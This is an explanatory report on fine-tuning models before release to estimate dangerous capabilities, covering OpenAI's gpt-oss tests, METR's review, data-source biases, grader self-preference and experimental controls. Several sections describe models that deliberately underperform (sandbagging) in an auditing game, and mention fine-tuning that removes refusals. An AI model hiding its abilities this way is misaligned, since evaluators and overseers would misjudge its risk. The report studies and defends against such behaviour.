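One of METR's urgent requests was for biology training data closer to ProtocolQA. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that test seemed especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High. OpenAI responded by adding the protocols in which o3 had inserted errors. It also fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

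The request improved the data where it mattered most, but the data for protocol debugging came from o3, which also fell short of experts on ProtocolQA. This is a weakness because the reassuring result in biology depends largely on that skill. Errors are easier to insert than to find, so o3 could still produce useful tasks, but experts might have written subtler ones.

Some reviewers gave opposing advice, including a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that its other tests did not measure the same skill and that removing it would leave a major gap.

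METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. The model card gives some information, including an indicative threshold of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but readers still cannot tell how much more the model would have had to gain from better data for OpenAI to classify it differently. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers share specific thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before testing begins.

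METR also disclosed the limits of its independence. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR edited a passage about the thresholds to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says that this was the only material edit and that its conclusions did not change. METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain.

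### Gaps in the data and later releases

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. They describe their data as relatively small and incomplete, and say collecting data for such advanced capabilities requires careful curation by experts. The cyber set, for example, covered cryptography well but contained no real-world vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers.

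The researchers also trained the model mainly to reason and use tools, although many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology-related datasets. An attacker could try to restore such documents through further pretraining, which the study did not test. As indirect evidence, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they scored about the same on biology, so restoring the documents may not bring quick gains. This evidence compares only two models, and the paper still lists further pretraining as a possible source of improvement.

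One training run cannot resolve all the uncertainty about the choice of data. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning set strongly affected how well an attack on a model's safeguards worked. They add that nobody yet knows which combinations of data and training settings a developer needs to try. OpenAI published results for one main mixture in each domain, with SFT as an extra check in cybersecurity.

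No developer appears to have published a comparable test of an open-weight model released in 2026. Casper and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Wallace and colleagues later presented OpenAI's study at a 2026 machine learning conference, where they reported the same overall comparisons and described the net new harm from the release as "limited". In a related field, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers attackers who fine-tune specialised biology models on public datasets.

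*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It describes how vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access and then published the weights, but its account of that release does not mention the partners fine-tuning the model.

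Tse and colleagues also assume a stronger attacker than OpenAI did. The best-equipped attackers they consider have proprietary data and resources comparable to those of a developer's own team. To represent these attackers, an evaluator would have to consider further pretraining as well as RL, and need expert data on the subjects OpenAI's mixture left out.

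## How the source of the data biases the capability estimate

The best-equipped attackers in Tse and colleagues' framework have proprietary data, and adding such data to a training set would probably raise the target model's score. Whether the higher score is a better estimate depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model's latent ability or what an actor with certain resources could make of the model. Capability imported from the data is an error in an estimate of latent ability, but it belongs in an estimate of what an actor could build if that actor could import the same capability.

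Under Li and Liu's test, an ability is latent if the original model could succeed given enough attempts, so the evaluator must state how many attempts are enough. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Two evaluators could disagree about whether the ability is latent simply because they allowed different numbers of attempts.

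### Which way each source pushes the score

The table below assumes that the evaluator is estimating latent ability.

| Source or fault | Bias | Mechanism | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak experts or a weak teacher | Too low | The target copies their errors | The trained model makes the same mistakes as its demonstrators | Grade the demonstrators and the target blind on the same tasks |
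| Correct text that the target cannot imitate | Too low | Training goes into style | Loss stays high, and answers change in tone but not in accuracy | Have the target reword the text, or train on its own successes |
| Narrow coverage | Too low on a broad test | Training misses some causes of failure | Scores rise only on the kinds of task in the training set | Add a few demonstrations of each missing kind |
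| Self-generated data with few successes | Too low | The grader has almost nothing to select | Most tasks never yield a correct attempt | Train on one or two demonstrations, then sample again |
| A stronger teacher | Too high | The target learns facts or methods it lacked | A weaker model improves about as much on the same data | Sample the original model many times on the newly solved tasks |
| Training items close to the test | Too high | The target learns the particular items | The gain shrinks on tasks from new sources | Search for overlap, and split the data by source |
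| Leaked answers | Too high | The target recalls or looks up the answer | Correct answers appear without working | Test on new, unpublished tasks |
| A grader related to the teacher | Too high | The grader rewards a familiar style | The score falls under a different grader | Regrade the same answers with experts or an unrelated model |

Biases in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a teacher's solutions might supply a conversion factor that the target never knew, which would raise the score, but cover only dilution errors, which would lower it. The final score could then be close to the truth by luck, and neither problem would be detectable from the score alone.

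Scores that are too low are harder to notice, because a model that lacked the ability would also score low. Comparing the target's wrong answers with its demonstrators' can help. If they shared 45% of their wrong answers before training and 70% after, the target has probably copied errors from the demonstrators.

### Test material in the training set

Information about a test can reach a model even if nobody trains on the test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, describes three ways this can happen, taken from earlier research. Items from one source can end up in both the training and test sets. A test item can be a near-duplicate of a training item, and a search for matching text will miss it. An evaluator can also use the same test repeatedly and keep whatever scores best.

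All three could happen with the faulty protein assays. One biologist might write a training protocol and a test protocol from the same laboratory notes. A second assay might have different reagents but the same mistake at the same step. Repeated testing is easier to overlook. Suppose an evaluator saves ten versions of a model during training, each with a true success rate of 50% on a 100-question test. If their chance errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would score about 58% on average. Versions from a single run make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. Choosing the version on a separate development set avoids it.

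*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a thorough overlap check that compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning, using the full text of each task instead of a summary. It left out the reference answers, so it would not detect two differently worded tasks that shared a solution.

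### Practice at the kind of task in the test

A training set with no test items still gives the model practice at the task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes such practice from leakage and considers it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Elicitation fine-tuning provides this practice on purpose. The problem the paper identifies arises in comparisons between models that have had different amounts of practice.

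Researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. This advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Many of the older models had been guessing before this training and improved by ten points or more.

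To test their explanation, the researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data. This gave them a lead over the other older models similar to the newer models' advantage, and training both groups on the same data removed it. Newer models had also shown no special advantage on two benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which is a more likely explanation than memorised answers.

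*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing it. The study used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put roughly 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the training and 88% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of a model's potential, and recommend direct testing to find out how it performs as released.

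These findings support giving every model in a comparison the same training data. They are weaker evidence about latent ability, because training on hundreds of thousands of examples may teach a skill as well as reveal one. Two models that score the same after such training may have differed in ability before it. The method also needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas an evaluator of a hazardous task may have a few dozen demonstrations and a much larger model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable.

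Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did not fine-tune the open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, which they say led them to underestimate those models' worst-case capabilities. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The unequal training exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over its competitors. It therefore does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little to what attackers could already do, although it leaves uncertain how much the release would add. The bias would be more worrying if a developer fine-tuned other companies' models and only prompted its own.

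### Gains in models that were not sandbagging

A large gain after training does not prove that the model was hiding an ability. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game treated such gains as evidence of sandbagging, and this misled them. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, improved by 10 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science after training on a single demonstration. The team still believed that it was sandbagging on that test.

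The team also trained a smaller Llama model that it knew was not sandbagging. This model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, whether the demonstration came from a reasoning task or a programming benchmark. The demonstrations may have taught the model something general, such as working through a problem before answering, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

The size of a gain also does not measure how much of a model's capability was hidden. Cedar, like Oak, scored higher after training than it did with its password.

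An evaluator estimating latent ability does not always need to know why the model underperformed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, because detecting it is harder. Claiming that the model was sandbagging requires more evidence. If a comparable honest model gains 10 points from the same demonstration, a 12-point gain in the target is weak evidence of sandbagging, while a 40-point gain is much stronger evidence. Comparable models are difficult to find, though. The blue team's reference model had 8 billion parameters, while the two sandbagging models had 70 billion.

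### Graders that favour the teacher's style

Style doesn't affect the score when a program checks a specific value, such as the corrected concentration in a protein assay. Longer answers usually need a person or another model to grade them, and a model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. This is a problem for elicitation by distillation because the target model learns to write like its teacher, so a grader similar to the teacher may overrate its answers.

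Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the copies against one another. To measure the bias, they calculated how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers in the comparison:

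excess = (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The figure for each pair is the average of its two students' excesses. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, with different graders.

| Relationship between the model that wrote the data and the grader | Average excess |
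|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model trained on the grader's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

An excess of 23.6% corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons under one judge and 38% under the other. Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no excess when those two models were the judges. The effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and strongest in the smallest students. It grew with the proportion of synthetic data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

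SFT on a teacher's answers produced the 23.6% excess, while training on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers produced an excess of 5.2%. Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the excess for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a grader whether it recognises the author would not reveal the bias.

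#### How large the bias is

Models can favor their own work even when the grading criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether answers met criteria that a program could also check. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly. But when code failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written the code. Most judges showed a much smaller effect, and a few showed none. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

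Some apparent self-preference may come from the difficulty of the problem, because a model that gets a problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. When it repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias in the opposite direction.

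In one reading comprehension experiment, a Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5%. It gave other models' wrong answers an even higher one, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. In a different experiment, a Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers by about 23 percentage points. Evaluators should measure the bias of their own grader, since a figure from a different model or task may be badly wrong.

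LLM judges can favour their own answers even when the author's name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own unlabelled medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference in blind grading when the models judged selections instead of generated text. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, no matter who had made it. The difference between the two studies fits the idea that blind judges respond to style, which a selection mostly lacks. Hiding names is still sensible because labels can introduce their own bias.

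#### Checking the grader

An evaluator can check whether a grader favors answers from a model distilled from its own family by having an unrelated grader score the same answers. Suppose a grader from the teacher's family scores the distilled version of the target model at 60 and the version trained on expert data at 40, while an unrelated grader scores them at 52 and 39. The distilled version's lead falls from 20 points to 13, so 7 points of it depend on the choice of grader. A small set of expert grades can then show which grader is more accurate.

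Expert grades can also help correct a biased grader. Li, Sun and colleagues used a separate set of examples to adjust a GPT-4 grader's scores. The grader's bias towards its students, measured as how much more it wrongly favoured them than other models, fell from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not help in this test. In expert iteration, the target model should not be the only grader of its own attempts, because each round of training could reinforce the errors it overlooks.

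### Controls that separate the sources

The following controls take extra training runs, but most of them reuse data that the evaluator already has.

#### Train on each source separately

The evaluator should train on expert solutions, self-generated solutions and a teacher model's solutions in separate runs, because a single run on all three would not show which source produced the improvement. Each run should start from the same copy of the original model and use a similar amount of training and tuning. The evaluator can then train on the mixture to find out whether the sources work better together.

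Labelling runs only as SFT or RL hides where the demonstrations came from. Li and Liu argue that a comparison between the two methods is "ill-defined" unless it specifies that source. If SFT on a teacher's solutions beats RL, the advantage may come from the teacher's solutions rather than from the training method.

#### Train a weaker model on the same data

Fine-tuning on the same data a weaker model that lacks the ability can show how much the data contribute. If the weaker model improves a lot, the data probably contain much of what the task requires. If it barely improves while the target model improves a lot, the target's gain probably depends partly on capability it already had.

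The weaker model used as the control must still be able to read the task, follow the format and learn from the examples. Otherwise its failure is weak evidence about the data. The weaker model may also have latent ability, as the smaller Llama's 10-point gain suggests. The grader should be unrelated to the teacher, because the bias Li, Sun and colleagues found was strongest in small students and could inflate the control's score.

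#### Plot the score against the amount of data

A trial run on a handful of examples gives one point on the curve of score against number of training examples. The evaluator can fill in more of the curve by training separate copies of the target on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples. If the score rises from 40 to 57 with the first ten examples and reaches only 59 with a thousand, the ability was probably latent, unless the early gain is only better formatting. A steady rise from 40 to 59 over the whole range suggests that the model learned the ability from the examples.

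Estimates of what an actor could build depend on whether the score is still rising at the end of the curve. If it is still rising at 1,000 examples, an actor who can collect 5,000 might do better. The score may level off with data from one source but keep rising with data from another, so a flat curve does not establish the model's limit.

#### Hold out whole types of task

Splitting protocols at random puts every kind of error in both the training and test sets. The evaluator can instead train the model to spot wrong dilutions and incubation times, then test it on missing controls and unsuitable reagents. If the model also improves on these new errors, the gain is unlikely to come from memorised items or a narrow trick. It could still come from the teacher rather than from ability the model already had, because a teacher can pass on a general way of checking protocols.

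A gain that does not carry over to the held-out types is also ambiguous. The training may have taught the model about particular errors, or the model may be underperforming separately on the held-out types, as Oak did on its capture-the-flag exercises. One demonstration from a held-out type can help distinguish these cases. If it restores performance on many different tasks of that type, the model probably already had the ability.

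### An invented example

Suppose a developer applies stricter safeguards to any model that solves at least 50% of 200 protocol-debugging tasks. The evaluator trains separate copies of the target model on three sources of data. The evaluator also trains a weaker model, the control, on solutions from a teacher that solves 63% of the tasks.

| Model and training | Score | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
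| Target, prompts only | 22 | The target can do at least this much without further training |
| Target, expert data | 34 | Prompting missed some of its ability |
| Target, self-generated data | 36 | The target can reach this level with a grader and no outside solutions |
| Target, distilled data | 51 | Someone with the teacher's outputs could build a model near the threshold |
| Control, prompts only | 10 | The control starts well behind the target |
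| Control, distilled data | 44 | The distilled data can greatly improve a weaker model |

The scores of 34 and 36 come from sources with different weaknesses, so their agreement makes an estimate in the mid-thirties more credible. But each method could still have missed a different part of the ability. A run that starts with a few expert demonstrations and continues with the target's own successes would test this. If it reached 46, both earlier scores would have been too low.

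The target's score of 51 does not show that it had this much ability before training. The control gained 34 points from the same solutions, compared with the target's 29, and reached 44, which narrowed its deficit to the target from 12 points to 7. Distillation closed 71% of the target's gap with the teacher and 64% of the control's. The data therefore seem able to supply most of what a model needs to score in the forties.

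Subtracting the control's gain from the target's would give −5, but an amount of latent ability can't be negative. The target had less room to improve, and the two models may have learned different things from the same solutions. The distilled target solves 102 of the 200 tasks and the self-trained version solves 72, so the distilled version solves at least 30 tasks that the self-trained version doesn't. A better test is to sample the original target 100 times on each of these tasks. If it solves most of them at least once, with sound working, much of the difference may be latent ability. If it almost never solves them, the distilled data probably supplied the ability.

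Training the control on the expert data would also help. If its score rose only from 10 to 13, that would show little sign of latent ability, and its jump to 44 would be stronger evidence that the ability was imported.

The decision depends on which source the evaluator accepts. If users can only prompt the model, the best available estimate of latent ability is about 36, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way on 200 tasks. That is clearly below the threshold of 50, unless both methods missed much of the model's ability. If the developer plans to publish the weights and the teacher is available to the public, the relevant score is 51, with a range of about 44 to 58. The evaluator then cannot rule out that the model reaches the threshold, and a cautious developer would apply the safeguards.

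The availability of the teacher could also change the answer. If the teacher is an unreleased model that outsiders cannot query, 51 overstates what attackers could do now, and the evaluator should repeat the run with the best public teacher. If the weaker control is already public, an attacker can reach 44 without the new model, so the new model adds only about 7 points. That matters for a decision based on the additional risk of a release, but not for a rule that applies to any model scoring 50 or more.

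The average of the three fine-tuned scores is about 40, which would put the model below the threshold. But this average measures neither the capability the model already had nor the capability somebody could add, because it mixes estimates of the first with an estimate of the second.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a fine-tuned score only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. A published evaluation should state:

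- whether the score estimates latent ability or what a particular actor could build, with the threat model and the number of attempts allowed
- the number of examples from each source, who or what wrote them, and how many the evaluator rejected
- the experts' or teacher's own score on the test, and whether the assumed actor could use the same people or model
- the score before training and after training on each source, including runs that brought no improvement
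- how the evaluator separated training tasks from test tasks, searched for overlap and blocked published answers
- which data decided when training stopped and which version to report
- who or what graded the answers, how the grader is related to the teacher, and how far its grades differ from those of experts
- the results of any controls, such as a weaker model, different amounts of data or held-out types of task
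- whether the comparison models received the same training, tools and number of attempts
- the margin of error and the threshold, with the date on which the evaluator fixed the threshold

A description of the training data should also include any missing checks. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training, states that its public record contains no item-by-item check for overlap between its 1,063 training prompts and its test prompts. It claims a clean separation for only five test items, so readers can judge how much weight to give the rest.
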